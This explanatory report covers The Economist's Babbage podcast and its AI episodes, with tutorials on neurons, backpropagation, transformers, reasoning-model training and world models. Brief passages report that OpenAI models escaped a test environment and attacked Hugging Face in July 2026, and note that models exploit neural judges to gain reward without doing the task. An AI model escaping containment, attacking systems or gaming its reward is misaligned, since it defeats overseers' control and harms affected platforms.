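# The Economist's Babbage podcast and its episodes on AI

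## What Babbage is and how it covers AI

Babbage is a science and technology podcast from The Economist, a London newsweekly. It is named after Charles Babbage, the 19th-century English inventor whom The Economist calls the grandfather of computing. A new episode comes out every Wednesday, and most now run for 35 to 50 minutes. The podcast covers all of science. Of the nine episodes from the second half of 2026 listed on the page for The Economist's *Anatomy of an AI attack*, three are about AI. The other six are about quantum computers, emergency medicine, a drug for narcolepsy, low-energy cooling, the philosophy of physics and the Nobel prizes.

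### History and hosts

The Economist made its first podcast in 2006, according to Axios' *The Economist adds podcast subscription tier* (2023). The Economist dates the first regular episode of Babbage to 13 May 2015. It lasted six and a half minutes and covered the effect of gadgets on teenagers' sleep and the billion-dollar startups of Silicon Valley. For the next year or so, correspondents discussed two or three news items in episodes of 10 to 15 minutes. AI was one topic among others, with items on software that priced fine wine (August 2015), Google's decision to give away its machine-learning system TensorFlow (November 2015), and a program's victory over a human champion in the first of five games of the board game Go (March 2016).

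Episodes had grown to between 20 and 30 minutes by 2021. During 2022 they settled at around 40 minutes and usually covered a single subject. The Economist promised "a deep dive on a different topic every week" in *Best of our "Babbage" podcast in 2022*. The Association of British Science Writers named Babbage the Best Science Podcast that year, according to the publisher's press release on Podnews, *The Economist announces the launch of Economist Podcasts+, an audio subscription service*. Babbage had released 576 episodes by 18 March 2026 (The Economist, 2026).

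Kenneth Cukier, an Economist journalist and co-author of the book *Big Data*, has been one of several hosts of Babbage, whose episode list starts in 2015. Others who took turns include Jason Palmer and Tom Standage in 2016 and Natasha Loder and Hal Hodson in 2021. By October 2022, The Economist's description of the programme named Alok Jha as host. Lifeboat Foundation's *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier* says Cukier was the host "for the past decade", which is true only if his later, occasional appearances are counted.

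Jha began presenting in 2021, while he was a science correspondent, and presented most episodes from 2022. He became The Economist's science and technology editor around April 2023. The Economist does not seem to have announced a handover. Cukier still presented a discussion of generative AI in April 2023, and he returned in early 2025 for a two-part series on whether AI could decode animal communication. Alex Hern, the AI writer, was credited on several episodes in 2026. Some of these, including *OpenAI’s alarming escape*, do not credit Jha, so Hern presumably presented them. The Economist now lists guests and hosts together, and the credits do not always show who presented.

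### How AI became a main subject

AI featured prominently in two episodes in July 2021. In one, the researcher Kate Crawford talked about the technology's hidden costs. The other covered AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In June 2022 Babbage devoted a whole episode to foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses. In its description, The Economist raised the possibility that their economic impact could be like electricity's. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT about half a year later, and at the end of December 2022 The Economist reissued the episode as "The tech behind ChatGPT".

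Babbage had four new episodes mainly about AI or robots in 2022 and at least ten in 2023.

A few terms recur in nearly all of the AI episodes. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on data sets the strength of the connections. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Generative AI is the wider class of AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ enough that Babbage devoted a two-part series to what AGI is.

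### Explainers, interviews and discussions

Many of the AI episodes are reported explainers, in which the host or a correspondent asks several people about a question and the producers edit their answers together. "How AI promises to revolutionise science", from September 2023, is typical. Jane Dyson, a structural biologist, explained why AlphaFold is useful and where scientists should be careful with it. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, presented a newer tool for linking genes to disease. A producer met two researchers who work on robots that run laboratory experiments by themselves.

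An episode like this lets listeners hear from people who use a tool as well as those who sell it, which is probably the best thing about the format. But having several speakers leaves less room for depth. A May 2023 explainer on whether generative AI could defeat biometric security, such as face and voice recognition, had six contributors in 39 minutes. Since the host also speaks, they had less than six and a half minutes each on average.

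An interview gives one guest nearly the whole programme. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had 44 minutes in September 2023, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had 39 that November. This gives listeners time to follow an argument from its premises and hear how the guest responds when Jha challenges it. But his questions are the only check on the argument, and many guests have a stake in the subject. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, and had a new book out. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who spent a late 2025 episode arguing that AI really is intelligent, is a Google executive and also had a book out.

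A listener's impression of AI depends a good deal on which interview they hear. In early 2025 The Economist released conversations with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, a few weeks apart. LeCun said that LLMs are the wrong route to the machines he wants, while Hinton said that neural networks already think and understand.

An episode about a person may not be an interview with that person, so it helps to check who the guest is. "Inside the mind of Demis Hassabis", from April 2026, is an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby had three years of access to Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, but his account is still second-hand.

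In discussion episodes, The Economist's journalists talk mostly to each other. Everyone credited on *How worrying is generative AI?* (April 2023) worked for the paper. Two correspondents explained how LLMs work and what risks they pose, an economics writer covered jobs, and the deputy editor covered regulation. These episodes are useful for learning how The Economist weighs a subject, and they include economics and policy, where a laboratory scientist might keep to technical matters. They are a poor way to test a factual claim, because the speakers are mostly relaying other people's work.

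The two episodes on the Hugging Face affair show the limits of Babbage's AI coverage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first episode had one outside guest, Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI. In the second, The Economist's staff discussed what an investigation had since found. Neither episode credits anyone from OpenAI or Hugging Face.

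These formats overlap. In a January 2024 episode, The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft at Davos, and Jha and a colleague added context afterwards.

### Who can listen

Babbage was free until the autumn of 2023. That September The Economist announced a podcast subscription, Economist Podcasts+, at $4.90 a month or $49 a year, and Axios reported that existing subscribers to The Economist would get it at no extra cost. Tobitt (2023), in *Why The Economist has put its podcasts behind a paywall*, reports that the weekly shows moved behind the paywall in the week of 1 November. John Prideaux, the director of podcasts, told her that it made little sense to sell a subscription to journalism while giving much of it away, and that better free podcasts risked taking customers from the paid business.

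The weekday editions of The Intelligence, a daily news podcast, stayed free, as did a few sample episodes of the other shows. A copy of Babbage's public feed from January 2024 has an episode for every week up to 25 October 2023 and then only three more in three months. Two of those three were AI episodes, the interview with Li and the one with Altman and Nadella. The feed lacks an interview with the philosopher Daniel Dennett about human and artificial intelligence, which The Economist dates to 27 December 2023, so that episode probably went to subscribers only. More recently, the directory Play Podcasts had only ten episodes of Babbage, with a median length of 43 minutes.

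Transcripts exist. Since about the spring of 2024 The Economist has pointed listeners to the podcast section of its website for them.

At the end of April 2026, The Economist still ended its episode descriptions by inviting listeners to subscribe to Economist Podcasts+. By late summer the line read "subscribe to The Economist", and The Economist didn't explain the change in the descriptions. It may have stopped selling the audio-only subscription, or it may just prefer to advertise the full one. The new wording is weak evidence either way.

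For non-subscribers, the main evidence of what an episode contained is its show notes, The Economist's published description of the guests and topics. The notes reliably list who took part but are less consistent in reporting what anyone concluded. Those for the March 2023 episode on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, report that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought it would matter little to the larger project of machine intelligence. "AI catastrophe could be around the corner", from March 2026, had two senior figures from Britain's AI Security Institute as guests. Its notes include the question of whether a catastrophe is imminent, but not either guest's answer.

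### Selected AI episodes, 2021–2026

The episodes below are a selection. It omits, among others, the series on AGI and a two-part series on AI and health from May 2024, which *Babbage* recommends to listeners of its later episode on AI in science. The format labels are judgements based on the credits, since The Economist does not sort its episodes this way. Where the show notes give no date, the month or season is inferred from the order of the episodes and the events mentioned in the notes.

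| Date | Title | Format | Guests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 July 2021 | Urban jungles | Interview, one of three items | Kate Crawford |
| 7 June 2022 | Artificial intelligence enters its industrial age | Explainer | Jack Clark, Reeps One, Kate Crawford (credits from the December repeat) |
| 2 August 2022 | How AI cracked biology's biggest problem | Interview and discussion | Demis Hassabis |
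| 16 August 2022 | Could artificial intelligence become sentient? | Explainer | None named |
| 18 January 2023 | How to detect a deepfake | Explainer | Patrick Traynor, Ilke Demir, Wendy Betts |
| 22 March 2023 | Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence? | Explainer | Maria Liakata, Gary Marcus |
| 26 April 2023 | How worrying is generative AI? | Discussion | Economist staff only |
| 31 May 2023 | What if generative AI destroys biometric security? | Explainer | Bruce Schneier, Matthias Marx, Katina Michael, Joseph Lindley, Scott Shapiro |
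| 5 July 2023 | Vint Cerf on how to wisely regulate AI | Interview | Vint Cerf |
| 13 September 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman on how to prepare for the age of AI | Interview | Mustafa Suleyman |
| 20 September 2023 | How AI promises to revolutionise science | Explainer | Jane Dyson, Pushmeet Kohli, Erik Bjurström, Ross King |
| 22 November 2023 | Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI | Interview | Fei-Fei Li |
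| 27 December 2023 | Daniel Dennett on intelligence, both human and artificial | Interview | Daniel Dennett |
| 24 January 2024 | Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision for AI | Interview and discussion | Sam Altman, Satya Nadella |
| March 2024 | The science that built the AI revolution | Explainer in four parts | Varied by part |
| Mid-2024 | AI meets reality: How to make robots for a human world | Explainer | Dinesh Jayaraman, Arjun Krishna, Jason Ma |
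| November 2024 | AI for science | Interviews and discussion | Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna, James Manyika |
| Early 2025 | Yann LeCun: the godfather of machine learning is building "a new revolution in AI" | Interview | Yann LeCun |
| Early 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton: AI is more human than you think | Interview | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Late 2025 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas: why AI really is intelligent | Interview | Blaise Agüera y Arcas |
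| 11 March 2026 | AI catastrophe could be around the corner | Explainer | Adam Beaumont, Jade Leung |
| 25 March 2026 | How AI is really being used in war | Discussion with a guest | James Lawson |
| 8 April 2026 | Inside the mind of Demis Hassabis | Interview | Sebastian Mallaby |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's alarming escape | Discussion with a guest | Andrea Miotti |
| Summer 2026 | Can robotaxis think more like humans? | Interview | Alex Kendall |
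| Early autumn 2026 | How to read the AI mind | Explainer | Cameron Berg, Robert Long, Derek Shiller |
| Second half of 2026 | Anatomy of an AI attack | Discussion | Economist staff only |

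## The 2024 series on how generative AI works

The Economist's *The science that built the AI revolution* (2024) is a four-part Babbage series that ran for most of March 2024, with Alok Jha as host. It began on 6 March with a 43-minute episode. The series covers AI from the first artificial neurons to the LLMs behind ChatGPT, and each part has its own question and guests.

The Economist's web page for part four, *How AI became generative*, offered transcripts only on request. The other sources are the show notes and a few quotations, which MIT's news office published because seven of the contributors came from MIT. Neither covers the science in much depth, so the research papers are a better source for it.

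### Part one: brains and artificial neurons

The Economist opened the series by asking what intelligence is and how human intelligence relates to artificial intelligence. Two of Jha's six guests were computer scientists: Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal, one of the "godfathers" of modern AI. The others were Daniel Glaser, a neuroscientist at London's Institute of Philosophy; Dawood Dassu and Steve Garratt of UK Biobank, a large British database of volunteers' health data; and Ainslie Johnstone, The Economist's data journalist and science correspondent.

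A neuron in the brain fires an impulse when the signals reaching it are strong enough, and otherwise stays silent. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts turned this into mathematics. They treated each neuron as either on or off, according to an article from the University of Houston, and proposed that groups of neurons could act like logic circuits. In today's notation, an artificial neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold θ follows this rule:

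output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 2, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, a single input of 1 is enough, which is OR. Rus told Babbage that the early neuron was "essentially a step function" and added, as quoted by MIT News, "You're either above or below a value."

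Modern networks keep the weighted sum but have mostly dropped the step. A common replacement passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance to brains goes beyond this. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, look almost nothing like what he expects to find in a brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that seem to point the other way, in which researchers used the internal activity of LLMs to predict how the brain's language areas respond to new sentences. The two findings are compatible because Zador is describing how the networks are built, while the studies compare patterns of activity. The history in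 part one is still correct, but the 1943 model of a neuron explains little about why ChatGPT works.

### Part two: how networks learn

The second part covered how machines learn and the mathematics that makes it possible. The Economist credits Glaser again, along with Pulkit Agrawal and Gabe Margolis of MIT, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who doubts whether machines understand anything.

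For a neural network, learning means changing the weights. Training starts with a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. For each weight, the training program then works out a gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. If the gradient is negative, raising the weight will reduce the error. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

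new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The step function had to be replaced because it is flat on both sides of its threshold. A tiny change in a weight therefore almost never changes the output, and the gradient is zero.

Backpropagation is an efficient way to find all the gradients at once. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, reusing at each layer what it has already calculated for the one after. The numbers in this example were invented for this report. A network has only two weights in a chain. It multiplies its input, 2, by the first weight, 0.5, and then multiplies the result by the second weight, 1. The target is 3.

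1. The signal after the first weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
2. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.
3. The second weight received a signal of 1, so its gradient is −4 × 1 = −4.
4. For the first weight, the −4 passes back through the second weight (× 1) and meets the input (× 2), which gives −8.
5. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the second becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

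The output is now 2 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.16, and the error has dropped from 4 to about 0.71. Another round brings the output to about 2.98. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the first round would have overshot to an output of 27 and an error of 576.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation can train networks with hidden units, which sit between input and output. As the weights change, these units come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying them. Rumelhart and colleagues said this ability to create useful new features distinguished backpropagation from earlier, simpler methods, such as the one for training perceptrons, an early kind of network.

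All of this requires a right answer to compare with the output, and often there isn't one. No one can list the correct position of every joint of a walking robot at every moment. In the episode, Agrawal called a simulation "a digital twin of reality" but said it comes without data, so his group uses reinforcement learning, "which is learning by trial and error", as MIT News quotes him. The program tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage. But a simulation never quite matches the real world, so a movement that works in simulation may fail on a real robot.

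Part two has aged well. Later in 2024, in The Economist's *The 2024 Nobel prizes* (2024), Jha and his colleagues discussed a physics prize for innovations that underlie machine learning. Ananthaswamy still included backpropagation among the basic ideas when he explained the mathematics of AI in the Mindscape podcast's *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics of Neural Nets and AI* (2025).

### Part three: data and graphics chips

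Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but neural networks didn't become dominant until the 2010s. In part three, The Economist attributed the change to big datasets and specialised chips, which it traced to the growth of the web and the design of 3D arcade games respectively. The guests were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Pietro Perona of the California Institute of Technology; Robert Ajemian and Karthik Srinivasan of MIT; Kelly Clancy, author of *Playing with Reality*; and Tom Standage, deputy editor of The Economist.

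The best-known of the datasets is ImageNet, which Li and her colleagues built from photographs on the web. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The labelling was too much for a small team, so the researchers paid many people to do it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The show notes don't credit any labellers, but The Economist later investigated their role in an episode of The Weekend Intelligence. It recommended that episode and this series to listeners of its Hinton interview.

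From 2010, the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, an older contest, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. Each program in the ImageNet contest could make five guesses about what a photograph showed, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

The winner in 2010 had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network now called AlexNet cut this to 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data, while the next-best team had 26.2%. Earlier entrants had designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for, but AlexNet learned its features from the images. By 2014 all the top teams relied heavily on the same general type of network. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction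 to Computer Vision* (2026).

Arcade games are relevant because of graphics chips (GPUs). To draw a 3D scene, a computer must do the same simple arithmetic for a huge number of points, and GPUs do many of these calculations at the same time. A layer of a neural network also consists of many multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and its makers trained it in five to six days on two gaming cards.

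In the episode, Ajemian concluded from this history that today's architectures are "not that different" from those built in the 1960s, 70s and 80s. The difference, he said, is that researchers then lacked big data and "tremendous compute" (MIT News published the remark). He is right about the parts, since weighted sums, layers and backpropagation were all in place by 1986.

But the ImageNet contest gives some reason to doubt that design changed little or mattered little. The dataset for classifying images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, yet the winning error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Faster chips may explain part of that. The contest's object-detection task, in which a program must find every object in a picture, offers a cleaner comparison. Russakovsky and colleagues followed a team from Amsterdam whose 2013 method had an average precision of 22.6%. Trained on the larger 2014 dataset,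 the same method reached 26.3%, and the team's new method reached 32.0%. Within a single year, the new method therefore added more than the extra data did.

The transformer is a harder case for Ajemian. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation, where the leading systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, and each step needs the result of the step before, so extra processors do little to speed up training on long sentences. A transformer handles all the words in a training sentence at once. In English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two transformers scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 26.4 and needed about 23 times as much computation to train.

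The transformer was a large change of architecture, though its main benefit was to let researchers use more data and more chips. Ajemian's claim is a useful correction for anyone who thinks a brilliant new algorithm explains everything since 2012. But taken literally, it understates the transformer's importance, because the data and GPUs would have helped less without a design that could use them.

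### Part four: how models became generative

The Economist described the algorithms behind generative AI as old ones "that had been taught some new tricks". Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Li, who thinks the existential fears are overdone, returned for this 49-minute finale, along with Ajemian and Glaser. The newcomers were Greta Tuckute of MIT, Lindsay Bartholomew of the MIT Museum, Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin, and Abby Bertics, the paper's science correspondent.

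Models that generate text are trained mainly to predict the next word. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the error, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is small if p is near 1 and large if p is near 0. Backpropagation and gradient descent then adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, as in part two. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

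To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Many image generators instead use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time.

Good predictions often depend on words that are far apart. In an example from Mahowald and colleagues, "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although six words stand between them, and not with "cabinet". Attention is the part of a transformer that makes such connections. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what this token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it will pass on). Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as:

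Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of components in each key, stops the scores from growing so large that the gradients almost vanish. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token then receives the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. A model predicting the verb in the example can give "keys" a high weight no matter how many words come between them.

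The original transformer ran eight of these operations side by side so that each could pick up a different kind of relation. When it generated text, it blocked each token from drawing on later ones, since otherwise the model could use the word it was supposed to predict. One drawback is the computation needed for longer text, because every token has a score for every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of scores.

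Ajemian gave listeners a much shorter account. MIT News quotes him as saying that current AI is "comparing something it's seen before to something it's seeing now". That is fair if it isn't taken to mean looking up stored sentences. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which four-word sequences often matched the training text but most sequences of five words or more were new. Models also pick the right verb form in nonsense sentences that nobody would have written before, so the comparison includes fairly abstract patterns.

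The notes don't include what Mahowald told Babbage, but in their paper he and his colleagues distinguish two abilities that people easily confuse. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a sense of what other people think. As evidence, they cite brain areas that respond when people read or listen but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. They also cite some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

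Mahowald and colleagues concluded that LLMs had nearly mastered the first ability, at least in English, but were uneven at the second, functional competence. One model, trained on about as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a grammar test where people score 89%. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three digits. They argued that next-word prediction alone was probably not enough for functional competence, and that models might need separate parts for language and thought, either built in or formed during training.

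*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the step from brains to minds, because an adult's language and thought can rely on different mechanisms without having developed separately. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, go further and argue that a powerful enough learner picks up a compressed model of the world from language itself. Mahowald and colleagues had allowed for this by accepting that much non-linguistic knowledge can be learnt from text. The distinction is still useful for deciding what a test measures, but the list of things LLMs couldn't do is badly out of date.

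### Reasoning models and agents

Much of the improvement since then came from using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, a method the series was too early to cover. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the training makes that working more effective. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with an ordinary LLM and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting its working in the required format, and nothing depended on how the working went. The training program then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

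advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all have the correct format, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely and that of the low-scoring ones less likely.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and reached 86.7% when its most common answer from several attempts was used. That is well above the average human competitor's score. Its working also grew longer during training, up to thousands of tokens per problem. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model began to go back over its earlier steps, though no one had given it examples of doing so.

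R1-Zero's output also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore added examples of readable reasoning, a second round of ordinary training and, near the end, rewards based on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the preference rewards came late because they were feasible only once the reasoning was solid. DeepSeek had not used neural networks to judge the reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit such judges, gaining reward without doing the task better.

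The series had already covered both ingredients, next-word prediction and Agrawal's trial and error. DeepSeek's results support Mahowald and colleagues on one point, since the big gains came from training beyond next-word prediction. They give less support to the idea of a separate module for thought, because DeepSeek did not add one, although specialised parts may have formed inside the network.

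Part four's account of LLMs still holds for the first stage of training. Lupyan and colleagues describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2026 as transformers that learned by predicting upcoming text. But part four's account no longer fully explains what those products can do.

It also leaves out agents, which are systems that act over many steps. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then predicts what to do next. When the series came out, Mahowald and colleagues had already described LLMs that could call on calculators and planning programs. Long tasks were difficult because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A model that checks its own work is more likely to catch such a mistake.

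## Do AI systems understand? What guests have argued

Babbage's guests broadly agree on how LLMs work, but not on whether LLMs understand anything. Geoffrey Hinton thinks they do. Yann LeCun thinks they don't understand the physical world, and Melanie Mitchell thinks the usual tests can't settle the question. The three made their fuller arguments in interviews and lectures elsewhere.

### Hinton on prediction

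In its notes for the March 2025 interview, The Economist describes Hinton as convinced that neural networks already think and understand, and that they may one day understand the world better than the human brain does.

Hinton gave his main argument that LLMs understand to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A program can predict the next word moderately well from a table of common phrases. After "fish and", it looks up how often "chips" came next. Hinton says critics have this kind of program in mind when they call LLMs "stochastic parrots", systems that repeat likely words without grasping them. But sometimes the next word is the first word of the answer to a question. A table is little help there, since people can word a question in endless ways. Hinton argues that a model has to understand the question to predict the answer really well,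 so training it to predict better forces it to understand.

Hinton thinks the meaning of "cat" is a large set of active features, such as being animate, hairy and domestic, and that "dog" activates an overlapping set. Networks learn these features from data, which is why he insists in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that they are not computer programs. He believes brains learn in a similar way at a very abstract level, though he told Mounk that how similar is a huge open question. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections and only a few billion experiences to learn from, while the biggest LLMs have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples.

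The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Real models make mistakes, and one that is usually right could be relying on shortcuts. Quanta Magazine concludes that generative AI seems to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that suit particular situations and sometimes contradict one another, whereas Hinton expects to find a coherent model of reality inside the network. His argument is a good reason to think that training pushes models towards understanding, but only experiments can show how far they have got, and the answer may differ between grammar and physics.

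### LeCun on world models

LeCun's first interview, in February 2025, came shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The Economist wrote in the episode notes that even reasoning models had a very limited understanding of the physical world. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not think LLMs were the way to build useful personal assistants, humanoid robots or driverless cars. He returned in early 2026 for *Can “world models” fix AI’s blind spots?*, by then executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs. A world model is an AI system's internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which it uses to predict what happens next.

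*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains why predicting words is much easier than predicting video. An LLM chooses from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens and can give each one a probability. For a single grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are 256^1,000,000 possibilities, a number with about 2.4 million digits. No one knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over so many. Much of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. A video of a road, for example, doesn't contain the information needed to work out how every leaf beside it will move.

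LeCun's solution is to ignore such details. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has two networks that learn together. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers that represents it. A predictor then uses that list to work out the list for a later observation. For a world model, the predictor also receives the action taken in between. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

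error = ‖Predictor(Encoder(x), a) − Encoder(y)‖²

Here x is the observation before the action a, and y is the observation after it. The system only has to approximate the encoder's version of y, not y's pixels, and the encoder can omit details such as the leaves.

The encoder can bring the error to zero by giving the same list for every input, but then the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty. Besides reducing the error, the training must push the encoder to keep as much information about the input as it can.

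A machine with a working world model could plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result came closest to its goal. LeCun says this would let it handle unfamiliar situations, whereas an LLM needs training for every situation and fails on unusual questions. He accepts that some newer systems search by generating many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best, but he says they are no longer pure LLMs. This makes his position harder to test, because it isn't clear how much of his criticism applies to the products people now use.

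According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun also compares the text used to train an LLM, which a person would need half a million years to read, with what a four-year-old has seen in about 16,000 waking hours. The amounts of data are similar. This suggests that vision is a very rich source, but it doesn't prove that text lacks the necessary information. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a powerful learner can pick up a compressed model of the world from language.

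Not everyone who builds world models shares LeCun's design. He appeared with Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind and Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway AI, and one topic was Google's Project Genie. Fortune (2026) describes Genie as generating photorealistic environments from prompts and predicting how they respond to a user's actions. It therefore produces images, which LeCun considers the wrong target. Genie makes his view that this approach works poorly look too strong, although a scene can look convincing and still get the physics wrong.

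### What AGI means, and whether the term is useful

Babbage's two-part series on AGI in 2024 covered how philosophers and scientists define the term. *AGI, part one* also covered how useful the concept is for understanding AI's progress, with guests including Mitchell, the philosopher Susan Schneider and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas. In part two, Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio joined a discussion of whether LLMs were the right technology to pursue.

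LeCun rejects the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. He also objects to the current approach, but not to the goal, and he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

Mitchell's doubts are about measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says that AI researchers divide the world into tasks and then treat success on them as success at the job. Her example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists. AI systems later beat doctors on image-reading benchmarks, but ten years after the prediction there is a shortage of radiologists, whose work is more open-ended than a list of tasks. An AI system could therefore meet a benchmark-based definition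 of AGI without being able to do most people's jobs.

Agüera y Arcas takes the opposite view in his late 2025 interview, titled "why AI really is intelligent". In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that the leading models already counted as AGI because they could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They accepted that the models had many flaws, but thought generality depended on the range of tasks a model could do, not on doing them perfectly.

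He and Mitchell could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The term is probably useful only when the speaker also says what test a system would have to pass.

### Cukier's case for human uniqueness

Kenneth Cukier, who has hosted many episodes, goes further than Mitchell. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he argued on another podcast in April 2023 that AGI may be impossible. His reasons probably draw on *Framers*, the 2021 book he wrote with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt, which argues that people think with mental models, or frames.

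Cukier explained the parts in *Framers*, an INET podcast interview. The first is causality. Someone who has seen butter melt on a stove can guess what will happen to zinc in a furnace. The second is counterfactual thinking, or imagining a world that doesn't exist. Climate scientists can't observe an Earth without people, so they simulate one and compare it with the real Earth. The third is constraints, which narrow endless possibilities to the few worth considering. Cukier said a computer could produce half a trillion counterfactuals in 30 seconds but couldn't pick out the meaningful ones in time.

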